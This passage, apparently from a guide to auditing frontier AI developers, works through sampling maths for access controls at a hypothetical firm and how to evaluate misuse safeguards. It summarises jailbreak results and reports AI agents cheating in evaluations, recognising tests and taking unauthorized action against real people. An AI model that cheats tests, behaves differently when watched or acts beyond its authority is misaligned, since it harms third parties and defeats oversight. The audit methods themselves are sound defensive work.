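
The auditor decides that 5 percent is the highest tolerable rate. If the true rate were 5 percent, a sample with no exceptions should be unlikely, which the auditor takes to mean a chance of 5 percent or less:

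0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) ≈ 58.4

so the auditor needs 59 grants. With 58, the chance of wrongly clearing a company whose true rate is 5 percent is still 5.1 percent, and with 59 it is 4.8 percent. If all 59 are in order, the auditor can report with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 5 percent of the logged grants lacked two approvals. The 95 percent describes how reliable the method is. It doesn't mean that Larkfield has a 95 percent chance of being in order.

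PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the standard on audit sampling, gives nearly the same example, in which no deviations among 60 items can support a tolerable rate of 5 percent. Plant inspectors use the same logic. In a guide from NAPPO, a plant protection organization, an inspector needs 29 samples from a lot of 1,000 to be 95 percent confident that no more than 10 percent are infested. Replacing 0.95 with 0.90 in the formula also gives 29.

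The sample size needed depends little on the size of the log. A sample of 59 is enough for 40,000 grants, and an exact calculation for Larkfield's 400 lowers the number only to 55. How the auditor chooses the grants matters much more. They have to come from the whole year, and the auditor should draw the random numbers after receiving the log, so that nobody at Larkfield can alter the chosen records beforehand.

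A random sample can also contain too few grants of a rare kind. If only 20 of the 400 went to accounts that programs use, a sample of 59 would include about three of them. Since such accounts are easy to forget, the auditor should check all 20 separately.

### What one exception does

Suppose that one of the 59 grants is faulty. An engineer got access late one evening in March with a single approval, and the second approval came nine hours later. The auditor now has to ask how often a company with a true rate of 5 percent would produce a sample with no more than one exception:

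0.95⁵⁹ + 59 × 0.05 × 0.95⁵⁸ ≈ 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.20

The first term is the chance of no exceptions, and the second is the chance of exactly one, which could be any of the 59. They add up to about 20 percent, so the auditor's confidence has dropped from 95 percent to 80 percent.

An auditor who had planned from the start to allow one exception would have needed to check 93 grants. But Larkfield's auditor, who has found one exception in the first 59, can't simply check another 34. Larkfield would then have two ways to pass, with a clean 59 or with one exception followed by a clean 34, and a company with a true exception rate of 5 percent would pass about 7.5 percent of the time. To keep that chance at 5 percent, the auditor has to check 90 more grants and find no further exceptions. Larkfield's auditor does so, and the final result is one exception in 149 grants.

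The cause of an exception matters as well as the number of exceptions. The PCAOB tells auditors to consider whether a deviation resulted from carelessness or a misunderstanding, or was deliberate. A mistake by a tired engineer at night is much less worrying than an approver backdating a form, though the formula counts each as one exception.

Even a clean sample would be limited evidence that Larkfield kept its promise for every grant, because a 5 percent failure rate would mean that 20 of the 400 grants lacked the required two approvals. Showing that the rate is below 1 percent takes 299 clean grants by the same formula, so the auditor might as well check all 400.

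Checking all 400 may be the better choice anyway. PCAOB justifies sampling by the time and cost of examining everything, but if the approvals and the access log are electronic, a script can compare them all in minutes. NIST (2016) describes automated assessments as this kind of test, comparing a desired state with the actual one. The auditor can then use the sample for questions that need human judgment, such as whether the engineer's stated reason for access was genuine.

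### Controls that don't suit sampling

Larkfield reviewed its access rights four times in 2025, and the auditor has to check all four reviews. An auditor who picked two at random would have a 50 percent chance of missing the July review, which was late. There are also too few reviews for the formula to be useful.

The intervals between the four reviews were 89, 97 and 84 days, so the second was five days over the limit. The auditor also needs the date of the last review in 2024, because the January review was on time only if the previous one took place on or after October 15. For each review, the auditor compares the list that staff used with the system's own list for that day, and checks that staff removed unnecessary rights within five working days. It also helps to check how long each review took, because someone who approves 200 rights in ten minutes has spent an average of three seconds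 on each.

A technical setting has no series of events to sample. For a cap on outgoing data, for example, the auditor reads the current value and every change made to it during the year. PCAOB adds that sampling generally doesn't apply to controls that rely on separating people's duties or that leave no documents behind. To confirm that Larkfield's access team doesn't also run the reviews, the auditor would check who has permission to do each job and watch who actually does it.

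### Grants that never entered the log

A sample drawn from the access log can't reveal access that was granted but never logged. The PCAOB likewise warns that auditors can't find items omitted from accounts by sampling the recorded ones. An auditor can instead start from the access that exists and check whether each grant was logged.

Larkfield had 190 access rights on January 1. Its log shows 400 grants and 380 removals during the year, so on December 31 there should have been

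190 + 400 − 380 = 210

The auditor watches an administrator run the query on the live system, so that nobody can filter the results, and the list has 211 entries. The auditor matches the names and finds that the extra one belongs to a new backup program. On October 29 an administrator added the program's account directly to a group that could read the weights, without a request or approval, by the route the auditor noticed in the walkthrough. The October review couldn't have caught the account because the review finished on October 12.

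The auditor compares the approved accounts with every account that read the weights during the year. Comparing only the totals could miss errors, because one unlogged grant and one unlogged removal cancel out. Comparing the accounts on a single day would miss anyone who gained access in May and lost it in June. Saving the access list automatically each day would be better still, because it would also show people who had access and never used it.

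### Records written afterwards

An approval dated March 8 may be genuine, or someone may have written it in December when the audit was approaching. Tamper-evident records make this much harder. Each new entry in the log includes a hash, the short code introduced earlier, computed from the new entry and the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

where H is the hash function. If someone inserts an approval into March, every later hash changes. If Larkfield sends the latest hash to the auditor each evening, the altered log will no longer match the codes the auditor already holds. Anyone who backdates an entry by a day or more will then leave a trace.

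Larkfield had no such log in 2025. The auditor can still compare the approvals with records that other teams keep, such as mail server delivery times or the vacation calendar, and can ask Larkfield to start sending hashes in 2026. If an approval is missing, the auditor should ordinarily count the grant as a deviation, as the PCAOB does when an auditor can't examine a selected item.

Hashes don't prove that an entry was true when someone wrote it. For example, one person may have used two accounts to record two approvals under different names. Brundage and colleagues think current methods don't allow audits that could rule out significant deception by the company, so an honest report on Larkfield would have to state that the auditor relied partly on the company's good faith.

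### Staff who hold back

Employees often know about faults that left no record, but they have several reasons to keep quiet. Homewood and colleagues list fear of retaliation from managers or coworkers, the belief that speaking up won't change anything, and worries about breaking a confidentiality agreement. Homewood and colleagues also cite research in which people acted dishonestly as a group when they shared a reward, and at a frontier developer that reward could be a model release or a rise in the company's value. Staff who know auditors will read their messages may also move sensitive conversations elsewhere.

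Proposed ways to help employees speak candidly to auditors include anonymous surveys, private interviews, protection for whistleblowers and a clear explanation of what confidentiality agreements allow. But anonymity is difficult in a small team. If six people manage access to the weights and the auditor talks to one of them for two hours, everyone will know who made a complaint. The auditor should interview all six for about the same time, without a manager or company lawyer present, and try to confirm what they say with records that the report can cite instead of the interviews.

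Homewood and colleagues also suggest bonuses for compliance and penalties for noncompliance. This looks like a risky way to get employees to speak up, because someone who loses a bonus when the auditor finds a deviation has a new reason not to mention it. Rewarding people for reporting faults would be safer.

At Larkfield, an engineer tells the auditor in confidence that approvers on the night shift sometimes leave a session open for a colleague to use. The tickets would not record this, so the auditor searches the 149 sampled grants for pairs of approvals that came from the same computer and finds none. The claim may still be true of other grants, so the auditor searches the full log, finds no match there either, and reports the weakness as possible but unconfirmed.

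### The results at Larkfield

| What the auditor checked | Result |
|---|---|
| 149 randomly chosen grants from the log | One had a single approval for nine hours |
| The log against the live access list | One program account had no approvals for 63 days, up to December 31 |
| All four access reviews | The July review was five days late; the others were on time and complete |
| The inventory against the storage systems | No unlisted copies found |
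| Approvals made by one person under two names | Possible, with no match in the log |

Larkfield broke its public promise at least twice and was late with a review. The nine-hour lapse didn't breach its objective for access to the weights, because the criteria set a limit of 24 hours. The backup program's account did breach it, so the auditor has to report that Larkfield failed to meet the objective.

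If the auditor had stopped at the sample, Larkfield could have truthfully announced that 148 of 149 grants were in order, and readers would not have known that an unapproved account could read the weights for two months. The access logs show that the backup program made only its scheduled copies, to a location already in the inventory. This makes harm less likely but doesn't change the verdict, because Larkfield had promised to control who could read the weights and had lost track of one account that could.

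## Testing whether a safeguard achieves its purpose

Larkfield also runs a filter that should stop people from using its models to plan cyberattacks. The auditor finds that the filter checked every request in 2025 and that staff reviewed every alert on time. But if the filter recognizes only crude requests, a careful attacker could still have got plenty of help from the models. As with xAI's input filter, the auditor can't tell from records whether the filter has this weakness and needs someone to try to get past it.

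Even a filter that blocks everything it should may not reduce risk much. People could easily get the same help from a weaker model, or blocked attackers could go to a competitor with worse safeguards. The auditor therefore also has to ask what would happen without the filter.

Whether safeguards work matters more now because developers rely on them more heavily. In *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Stein-Perlman (2025) points out that a company can argue either that its model lacks dangerous capabilities or that the model is safe despite having them. Until about May 2025, AI companies said their models lacked such capabilities. By August, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had said their most powerful models might have dangerous capabilities in biology.

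### The UK institute's five steps

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published a method for evaluating safeguards, *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, in February 2025. The method covers technical measures that stop users from getting harmful information or actions from a model. It doesn't cover protection against theft, such as Larkfield's access controls. A companion template lists concrete questions for developers to answer. AISI expected to update the principles as the field advanced, but its list of later research includes no revised edition.

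The developer writes down the requirement its safeguards must meet, which attackers it has in mind and what it assumes. In AISI's example, a usage policy that forbids malicious cyberattacks becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent them. Publishing a rule against something doesn't by itself prevent it. When Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model in June 2026, it said it had made the model "safe for general use". An auditor couldn't test that claim without knowing which attackers and which harms Anthropic meant.

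*Describing the safeguards.* AISI distinguishes three kinds of safeguards. System safeguards stop users from getting harmful behavior out of the model, access safeguards keep dangerous people from using it at all, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two effective over time. An auditor should look closely at maintenance, because filters become less effective without it.

Evidence about whether a safeguard works can come from red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, from existing collections of test requests, or from automated attacks. AISI recommends that outsiders either gather some of this evidence or assess what the developer has gathered. Gathering it is better, because someone who only reads the developer's results may not notice that nobody tried a particular attack.

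New techniques for getting around a model's safeguards, called jailbreaks, can defeat a filter that was strong when the model came out. The developer therefore plans regular tests and improvements.

To judge whether the evidence is enough, the developer combines it with the reassessment plan into an argument that the safeguards meet the requirement and will continue to meet it. AISI wants developers to show this argument to outsiders who can criticize it, and sees value in publishing it, with redactions if necessary. In its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2*, Meta similarly commits to "demonstrate externally" that its safeguards are sufficient, so an auditor could ask Meta for the demonstration.

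As with other voluntary measures, the developer writes the requirement, so Larkfield could follow all five steps with a filter meant to stop only people with no technical skill. The steps also don't establish how hard a safeguard should be to defeat.

### From hours of effort to a level of risk

*An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, a later proposal by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, describes how a hypothetical developer could connect its test results to a decision about release. Red-teamers estimate how much effort it takes to evade the safeguards. The developer then puts that estimate into an "uplift model", along with tests of the model's dangerous capabilities and an analysis of likely attackers, to estimate how far the safeguards reduce real misuse.

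A much simpler version with invented numbers shows the idea. Suppose N people a year would try to use a model for a certain attack, and a share q of them would get past the safeguards. An attacker succeeds with probability s₁ with the model's help and s₀ without it. The model then adds

N × q × (s₁ − s₀)

successful attacks a year. With 20 would-be attackers and success rates of 2 percent and 0.5 percent, a model with no safeguards adds 0.3 attacks a year, or about one every three years. Safeguards that stop nine in ten of these people reduce this to 0.03, or about one every 33 years. If the developer had decided in advance to accept no more than 0.05, it could release the model with these safeguards, but not with safeguards that stop only half of the attackers.

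Measuring how many hours a bypass takes is much easier than knowing how many people would try one and how many of them would give up after ten hours. An auditor should therefore find out how far each guess could change before the decision changed. In this example, the release is acceptable with 33 attackers a year but not with 34.

The share of people who get past the safeguards can also rise suddenly, because one person can find a bypass and give it to everyone else. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* therefore recommends that developers continuously estimate the risk after release, for example by repeating tests or rewarding people who report jailbreaks. If the estimated risk becomes unacceptable, the developer improves the safeguards or changes how it offers the model.

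### What the auditor measures

Larkfield's auditor needs at least four figures, and each can look better than the protection really is.

| Measure | How the auditor gets it | How a good figure can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests stopped | Send harmful requests, some of them disguised, and have experts judge the responses | A real attacker's requests may be harder to recognize |
| Legitimate requests refused | Send ordinary requests and check the refusals | A low average can hide frequent refusals for one group, such as security researchers |
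| Share of traffic covered | Compare the filter's log with all requests, for every product | An attacker can choose a product without the filter |
| Time to detect and respond | Stage misuse from test accounts and time how long staff take to stop it | A short average can hide a few cases that lasted for weeks |

The first two figures trade off against each other, since a filter that blocks every request stops all misuse but also refuses every legitimate request. Even a small error rate matters when harmful requests are rare. Suppose Larkfield gets a million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful, and the filter stops 99 percent of the harmful ones but also refuses 1 percent of the rest. It stops 99 harmful requests and refuses 9,999 legitimate ones, so only about 1 in 100 refused requests is harmful. Larkfield would be under pressure to loosen the filter, and staff who review refusals would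 see almost nothing but false alarms.

A safeguard has to cover nearly all traffic. If a filter stops 99 percent of the harmful requests it checks but checks only 90 percent of traffic, it stops about 89 percent of harmful requests overall, assuming they are spread evenly. An attacker who finds the unchecked tenth will send every harmful request through it, and the filter will stop none of them.

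Auditors should compare the developer's response time with the time that misuse takes. If an attacker needs three days of the model's help, suspending the account after six hours prevents most of the harm, but waiting a week prevents none of it.

Judging responses also takes expertise. A model may answer a forbidden question with vague or wrong information that helps nobody, and software that counts every answer as a failure would make the safeguard look too weak. Software that misses a harmful answer would make it look too strong. Human experts can't read hundreds of thousands of responses, so they should at least check a sample of the software's verdicts. (The institute has also published a statistical framework for assessing such automated graders, according to AISI.)

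### What 300 clean trials show

Suppose the auditor draws 300 requests at random from a large collection of harmful ones, and the filter stops all 300. If p is the filter's true failure rate on that collection, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, by the same formula that the auditor used to sample access records. Setting this chance to 5 percent gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

so the auditor can report with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 percent. There is also a shortcut. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small, so after n trials without a failure the limit is roughly

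p ≈ 3/n

With 3,000 clean trials, the limit would be about 0.1 percent.

This is a useful result about the requests in the collection. It says much less about an attacker, who can try again after a refusal. If each attempt has an independent 1 percent chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.99ᵏ

The chance that at least one attempt gets past the filter is 63 percent for 100 attempts and 95 percent for 300. If Larkfield suspends people after five attempts, the chance falls to about 5 percent, provided they can't open new accounts. The filter, the account checks and the speed of suspension therefore need testing together as well as separately.

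A more serious problem is that failures are rarely random. Suppose the filter always misses one unusual kind of request, which makes up 1 in 100,000 of the collection. A random sample of 300 has about a 0.3 percent chance of including one, so the filter will almost certainly pass. The auditor would then be correct to report a failure rate below 1 percent, even though an attacker who discovers the weakness can get through every time.

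Testing a larger sample from a collection of known attacks helps only if the collection contains the attacks people will use. Someone may invent a new attack next month, so the auditor also needs people who search for weaknesses as an attacker would.

### Expert testing with a stated budget

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes between confirming a developer's own tests and testing robustness with different methods. Even if confirmation shows that Larkfield ran its 300 trials correctly, a robustness test can show that they were the wrong kind of trial. In adversarial testing, a kind of robustness test, experts try to get around the safeguards. According to the Forum, these experts need experience in attacking AI systems and knowledge of the subject, because a chemist may recognize a disguised request that a programmer would miss. They also need a model with representative safeguards, a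 list of known weaknesses so that they don't spend days rediscovering them, and a clear definition of forbidden content.

A useful report states how much time, expertise and inside knowledge the testers had. "We found no bypass" could describe an afternoon's work by one person or a month's work by ten specialists. A more informative statement would be "Four specialists spent 200 hours on the version that customers use, without knowing how the filter works, and found no way to get detailed help with an attack." Readers can then compare the testers' resources with those of the attackers they are worried about. A criminal group with more time or an insider's knowledge might still succeed.

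The Forum warns reviewers about developers who treat a lack of evidence of a weakness as evidence that none exists. A search that finds nothing is some evidence, but how much depends on how good the search was. One way to check is to give the testers a copy of the system with a planted weakness they haven't been told about. If they miss it, their failure to find anything in the real system shouldn't reassure anyone.

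The right budget also depends on who can use the model. The Forum suggests that tests of a model with few users focus on sophisticated attackers who might invest a lot of effort. For a widely available model, testers also have to consider what unskilled people could achieve by persisting.

Tests can cause harm. In 2026 AISI disclosed that agents in one of its own routine cyber evaluations had taken sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations. An auditor who plans to test dangerous capabilities therefore has to show that the test environment is secure before the developer hands over a model with reduced protections.

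### What outside testers have found

Outsiders have tested the safeguards of several recent models, and most have found ways around them. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on evaluations since November 2023. Every system AISI tested was still vulnerable to some form of bypass, according to CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance*. But BABL AI's *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards* reports that some newer safeguards took far more time and expertise to defeat. Protection was weaker outside heavily defended areas such as biological misuse, so a good result in one area doesn't show that the whole model is well protected.

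In April 2026 the institute tested the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Decoder reports that the institute's researchers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, one that works on a whole class of harmful requests. It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had flagged, including tasks in which the model acts over many steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem in the deployed version prevented the institute from verifying the final setup, so the public has only OpenAI's word that the new safeguards are better.

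This bypass exposed a highly capable model. GPT-5.5 passed an average of 71.4 percent of AISI's expert-level cyber tasks, compared with 52.4 percent for GPT-5.4, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

The institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6's launch, some within hours. Penligent, a security vendor that summarized OpenAI's system card (the safety report published with the model), writes that the jailbreaks seemed to leave the model's hacking ability intact. OpenAI said it had reproduced and mitigated the reported attacks before release, but the institute expected more red-teaming to uncover similar ones. An auditor should therefore count OpenAI's response as several valuable repairs, not as proof that the safeguards now meet their requirement.

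Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, the US government imposed export controls on it. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended the model for everyone because it couldn't quickly verify users' nationality.

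Anthropic then tested less capable models. Several could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code. If that is right, the bypass gave an attacker almost nothing new, so the safeguard's failure to block something it was set to block had little effect on risk. Anthropic deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, to leave a margin of safety around the dangerous ones, and it says this bypass let through only requests within that margin.

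The company trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing unit, examined the safeguards before and after the change. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong", but doesn't say in its post how long they tested or what they tried. The 99 percent figure also covers only the reported technique, so it doesn't measure the strength of the safeguards as a whole.

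Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags harmless coding requests more often, but gave no figure. IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* reports that a benchmarking group, BridgeMind, saw Fable 5's debugging score fall from 86.2 to 25.9 because so many tasks went to an older model. Nobody has independently verified those scores. An auditor could measure the increase by running the same legitimate requests through both versions of the classifier and publishing both refusal rates.

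Amazon's part in the case is encouraging because its researchers reported a weakness that could cost their employer money. Amazon had invested $13 billion in Anthropic, according to Jacobs in *Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown ends with tougher safeguards and federal approval*.

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, ran the same automated attacks on four models under identical conditions. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates what an attacker using FAR.AI's tools would spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. Grok 4.5 cost $58 to break across all the domains tested, and $24 for cyberattacks alone. Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300 to break. The testers found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol after several hundred thousand prompts in total, and estimated that finding one this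 way would cost more than $14,000.

The result for GPT-5.6 Sol looks surprising next to AISI's success against GPT-5.6 in every round. OpenAI may have fixed the weaknesses by the time FAR.AI tested the model. Skilled people can also find attacks that an automated search misses, and FAR.AI reports that expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks for some models about tenfold. FAR.AI rightly calls its leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health", because a low price is strong evidence of a weak safeguard but a high price shows only that one set of tools didn't break it.

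Readers learn little from a report that no universal jailbreak exists unless they know how the testers defined "universal." An attack that works on 70 percent of harmful requests would be extremely useful to a criminal, but it wouldn't count as universal on the leaderboard. Anthropic uses the word for a jailbreak that unblocks a wide range of harmful behaviors, without giving a percentage.

Anthropic has proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria: how far they take the attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone can turn them into a real attack, and how easily people can find them. This would help distinguish the Fable 5 case from the GPT-5.5 one, where the bypass covered every flagged request on a highly capable model. Anthropic benefits from a scale that makes its own incident look minor, so the auditor should do the scoring.

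### Whether developers choose the tests

A developer can choose its testers, decide what they see and supply the harmful requests. In the GPT-5.5 test, OpenAI selected the requests and a bypass still worked on them, which is convincing evidence of a problem. A clean result on the same requests would have been much less convincing, because OpenAI might have picked ones that its filter handled well.

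The choice of attack can also distort a result. AISI published a case study in which an evaluation's policy for selecting attacks could undermine claims that a monitoring system is reliable.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors define the metrics and criteria instead of validating those the company has preselected, and that they protect the criteria against gaming. At Larkfield, the company could supply half of the requests and the auditor could write the rest in secret. If the filter does much better on Larkfield's half, that difference is a finding. Outsiders can also test a public model without negotiating special access, though they can't see safeguards that protect models used only inside a company. Some developers do allow tests of these internal safeguards, and in July 2026 the institute published early lessons from red-teaming frontier companies' internal monitors.

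### Whether models behave differently in tests

A model that recognizes a test may refuse more than it would with a real customer, which makes the safeguards look stronger than they are. It may also hide a dangerous ability, which makes them look less necessary than they are. Both are plausible, since AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and an agent it placed in an isolated test environment worked out the institute's name and inferred the identity of one of its staff.

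Some safeguards are more likely than others to behave differently in a test. A limit on the number of requests works the same way in a test as in ordinary use. A separate classifier that sees only the text of a request probably has fewer clues about who is asking than an agent that can explore its surroundings. Test results are most doubtful for safeguards that depend on the model's own willingness to refuse.

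For those safeguards, the auditor can test the public product from ordinary accounts, without telling the team that runs it, and vary the wording and setting to see whether the results change. Reading full transcripts also helps, because a score alone won't show that a model cheated or mentioned being tested. Comparing refusals in the test with refusals of similar real requests would be better still, if the company can share them without exposing its customers. None of this can prove that a model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it, which is a good reason to want at least one strong safeguard outside any model with dangerous capabilities.

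### Whether results are already out of date

Test results can go out of date because developers constantly update their models and filters, and attackers learn new methods. In February 2026 the institute introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Anyone who had certified such a system in January because experts had searched for a universal jailbreak and found none would have had to reassess it.

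Some test results stay useful longer than others. A successful attack remains useful for years, because the auditor can rerun it after each update to check that the weakness hasn't returned, which is inexpensive and largely automatic. An estimate that experts need 200 hours to find a bypass goes out of date much faster, since a new tool could reduce that time to an afternoon, and updating the estimate means paying experts to search again. The auditor should therefore record the exact version and settings for every result, and test again after a repair. The test after a repair is easily missed, as happened with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, whose final configuration was not verified.

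## How often to audit and when a finding expires

If nobody else is checking, a control that lapses soon after an audit stays lapsed until the next one. The time between audits therefore affects how long people go unprotected.

### A model of lapses between audits

Suppose a control works on the day of an audit and then lapses at a constant rate r per month. The chance that it still works t months later is

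e^(−rt)

If nobody restores a lapsed control until the next audit, T months after the last one, the average share of time it operates is the average of this chance over the interval:

(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ e^(−rt) dt = (1 − e^(−rT)) / (rT)

If a control lapses at a rate of 5 percent a month and is audited yearly, rT (the lapse rate times the time between audits) is 0.6, and the control operates about 75 percent of the time. The 5 percent rate is invented, because the evidence on card companies and hospitals shows that measures lapse but gives no general rate.

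| Time between audits | Share of time operating | Days out of action per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 98% | 9 |
| 3 months | 93% | 26 |
| 6 months | 86% | 50 |
| 12 months | 75% | 91 |
| 24 months | 58% | 152 |

A control that nobody ever audits has only a 17 percent chance of still operating after three years (e^(−1.8)).

Engineers use the same model for safety equipment that can fail without anyone noticing, such as a valve that should close when a tank is about to overflow. The 61508 Association's *Reliability* (2024), a guide from an industry group for functional safety, plots the chance that the device has failed as a sawtooth that climbs after each test and drops to zero at the next. When the failure rate r multiplied by the test interval T is small, the device is out of action for about rT/2 of the time on average, so halving the interval roughly halves the time without protection.

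Lundteigen and Rausand's *Calculation of PFD using RBD* also shows how to estimate how long a device has been broken when a test finds the fault. For the invented control with yearly audits, the estimate is 6.6 months. An auditor who finds a lapse should therefore get the control restored and also ask what happened while it was off.

Engineers have the advantage of often knowing the failure rate. One component in Lundteigen and Rausand's slides would pass about 56 yearly tests before failing one. Even so, the 61508 Association warns that rates for similar components can differ from the norm by a factor of three in either direction. If the true rate for the invented control were a third of the assumed 5 percent, yearly audits would keep it operating 91 percent of the time. If the rate were three times as high as assumed, they would keep it operating only 46 percent of the time. With quarterly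 audits the range is 98 to 81 percent, so auditing more often reduces the effect of a wrong estimate.

### Missed lapses, slow repairs and alert staff

The simple model assumes that every audit finds every lapse, that the company repairs it the same day and that staff never notice one themselves. Suppose instead that an audit finds a lapsed control with probability d, independently each time. Over many audits, the share of time it operates falls to

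[d / (1 − (1 − d)e^(−rT))] × (1 − e^(−rT)) / (rT)

If audits catch half of the lapses, yearly audits give 52 percent protection instead of 75 percent. Slow repairs also reduce protection, especially when audits are frequent, because each month of delay is then a larger share of the time between audits.

Staff who notice lapses themselves change the result the most. If they restore a lapsed control after four months on average, it operates about 85 percent of the time over three years, even without audits.

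| Assumption, with r at 5% a month | No audits for three years | Yearly audits | Quarterly audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The simple model | 46% | 75% | 93% |
| Audits miss half of the lapses | 46% | 52% | 82% |
| Repairs take a month | 46% | 73% | 89% |
| Staff restore lapses after four months on average | 85% | 88% | 94% |

An auditor should find out how staff discovered past lapses and how long it took them. A company with good internal checks may need fewer outside audits, although the auditor has to confirm from time to time that those checks still happen.

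Auditing more often doesn't help with lapses that the audit can never find; only varying the method does. The 61508 Association calls such faults "residual" and counts them over the whole life of the equipment, because no test resets the count. Larkfield's unlogged backup account would have been one if the auditor had only ever sampled the access log. If a fifth of the invented lapses, or 1 percent a month, are like this, there is a 30 percent chance that at least one has happened after three years, whether the auditor came yearly or weekly.

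The constant rate is also a simplification. Lapses probably cluster around reorganizations, staff departures and hurried releases, which is one reason to audit when these events occur as well as on a regular schedule.

### Calendar, events and continuous monitoring

Homewood and colleagues distinguish reviews that happen ad hoc, at fixed times or after particular events. Their minimal approach uses ad hoc reviews, and both stronger approaches schedule a review every 12 months. Ad hoc timing is the weakest choice, since it lets a company invite the reviewer in when everything is in order. A fixed date prevents that, but a developer could release several models between yearly reviews.

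Brundage and colleagues would match the timing to how quickly the thing under audit changes:

- *By the calendar*, perhaps once or twice a year, for slow-moving parts of the organization such as governance, safety culture and incident response.
- *After an event*, such as a training run, a release or an incident, to test whether the company applied its controls and made reasonable decisions about the risk.
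- *Continuously and automatically*, for settings and model behavior that can change from one day to the next.

A rewritten safety framework should count as an event too, because it can change what the company has promised overnight.

An audit triggered by an event depends on someone recognizing the event. In the dispute over Google's Deep Think, the company and its critics disagreed about whether an update ran on a new model. If a new model triggers an audit, a developer has a reason to call its next model an update. The contract should define the triggering events in advance, where possible using facts an outsider can observe, such as a new model name or a large jump on a named benchmark. The auditor should also watch release notes and news reports instead of waiting for the company to report an event.

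Continuous monitoring suits a control like the cap on outgoing data. A script reads the cap every few minutes, records it and alerts the auditor if it rises above the agreed limit. But a script can check only what a computer can read. For example, it can confirm that two accounts approved a request, but not whether either person thought about it.

Someone, perhaps an evaluator inside the company, also has to respond to the alerts. Collecting data isn't enough, since hand-washing in hospitals eventually declined while the electronic badges were still recording it. The monitor can lapse too, so the auditor can test it by arranging a harmless breach, such as raising the cap on a system that holds only dummy files, and timing how long the alert takes to arrive.

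### Findings that expire

Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit finding state the assumptions it depends on and expire when those assumptions no longer hold. A certificate would name the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the model. It would also define which changes are material, meaning large enough to require a new review. The company would tell the auditor about planned changes, and after a material change the auditor would flag or downgrade the certificate until the new review was complete. A simpler version gives each finding an end date.

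There are precedents in other fields. Companies with information security certificates must maintain their controls continuously, and aviation organizations must seek an amendment to their approval when a change means they no longer meet its requirements.

Part of an audit report never expires. If Larkfield finished an access review on October 12, that will always be true. What goes out of date is the reader's inference that the company still reviews access properly. An auditor should keep these two kinds of statement apart, and put conditions only on the second:

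| Finding at Larkfield | What it assumes | Ends immediately if | Otherwise ends after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people approve access to the weights | The same access system and approval rules | The company moves the weights to a new system | 3 months |
| A thief couldn't copy the weights within 24 hours | Weights of one terabyte and a cap of 10 megabytes per second | The cap rises or the company releases a smaller model | 1 month, unless a script reads the cap |
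| Four specialists found no way past the filter in 200 hours | The tested model, filter and settings | Any of these changes materially, or someone publishes a new kind of attack | 3 months |
| A board committee reviews safety decisions | The same powers and membership rules | The board rewrites them | 12 months |

The second row shows why the conditions have to be specific. If Larkfield doubled the cap, every approval would still be in order, but the finding would be false.

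The interval model can help set the end dates. At the invented failure rate of 5 percent a month, the chance that a control is still working drops below 90 percent after about two months, below 80 percent after four and a half months, and below 50 percent after 14 months. A reader who needs to be 90 percent sure that the control still works could therefore rely on a finding for only about two months.

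Deciding which changes are material is harder, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on this for AI. Developers update their systems so often that no finding would last a week if every change ended it, but if only a new model did, a company could weaken its filter several times and keep the certificate. A sensible compromise is to rerun the automated tests after every change and call the experts back only if the results shift by more than an agreed amount.

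The auditor should compare each update with the version the experts tested, not with the previous update. Suppose a filter misses 2 percent of harmful requests and the agreed limit is a rise of one percentage point. If the auditor compared each update with the one before, ten updates that each added half a point would all pass, and the filter would end up missing 7 percent. If the auditor compared them with the tested version, the third update would exceed the limit because the total rise would be 1.5 points.

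### Announced and unannounced checks

If a company knows when an audit is coming, it can improve its practices just for the audit. US air pollution monitoring provides unusually good evidence of this, because satellites can measure the air when the official monitors are off. To save money, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) let many sites measure particles only every sixth day, on dates it published in advance. Zou (2021) used 13 years of satellite readings to compare pollution around these sites on monitored and unmonitored days in *Unwatched Pollution*. Particle pollution was 1.6 percent lower on monitored days, and over 7 percent lower where a county had recently come close to the legal limit. There was no such gap at sites with daily monitoring, and the gap at the other sites disappeared when the EPA retired the monitor. Cities were also 10 percent more likely to ask residents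 to cut pollution on monitored days.

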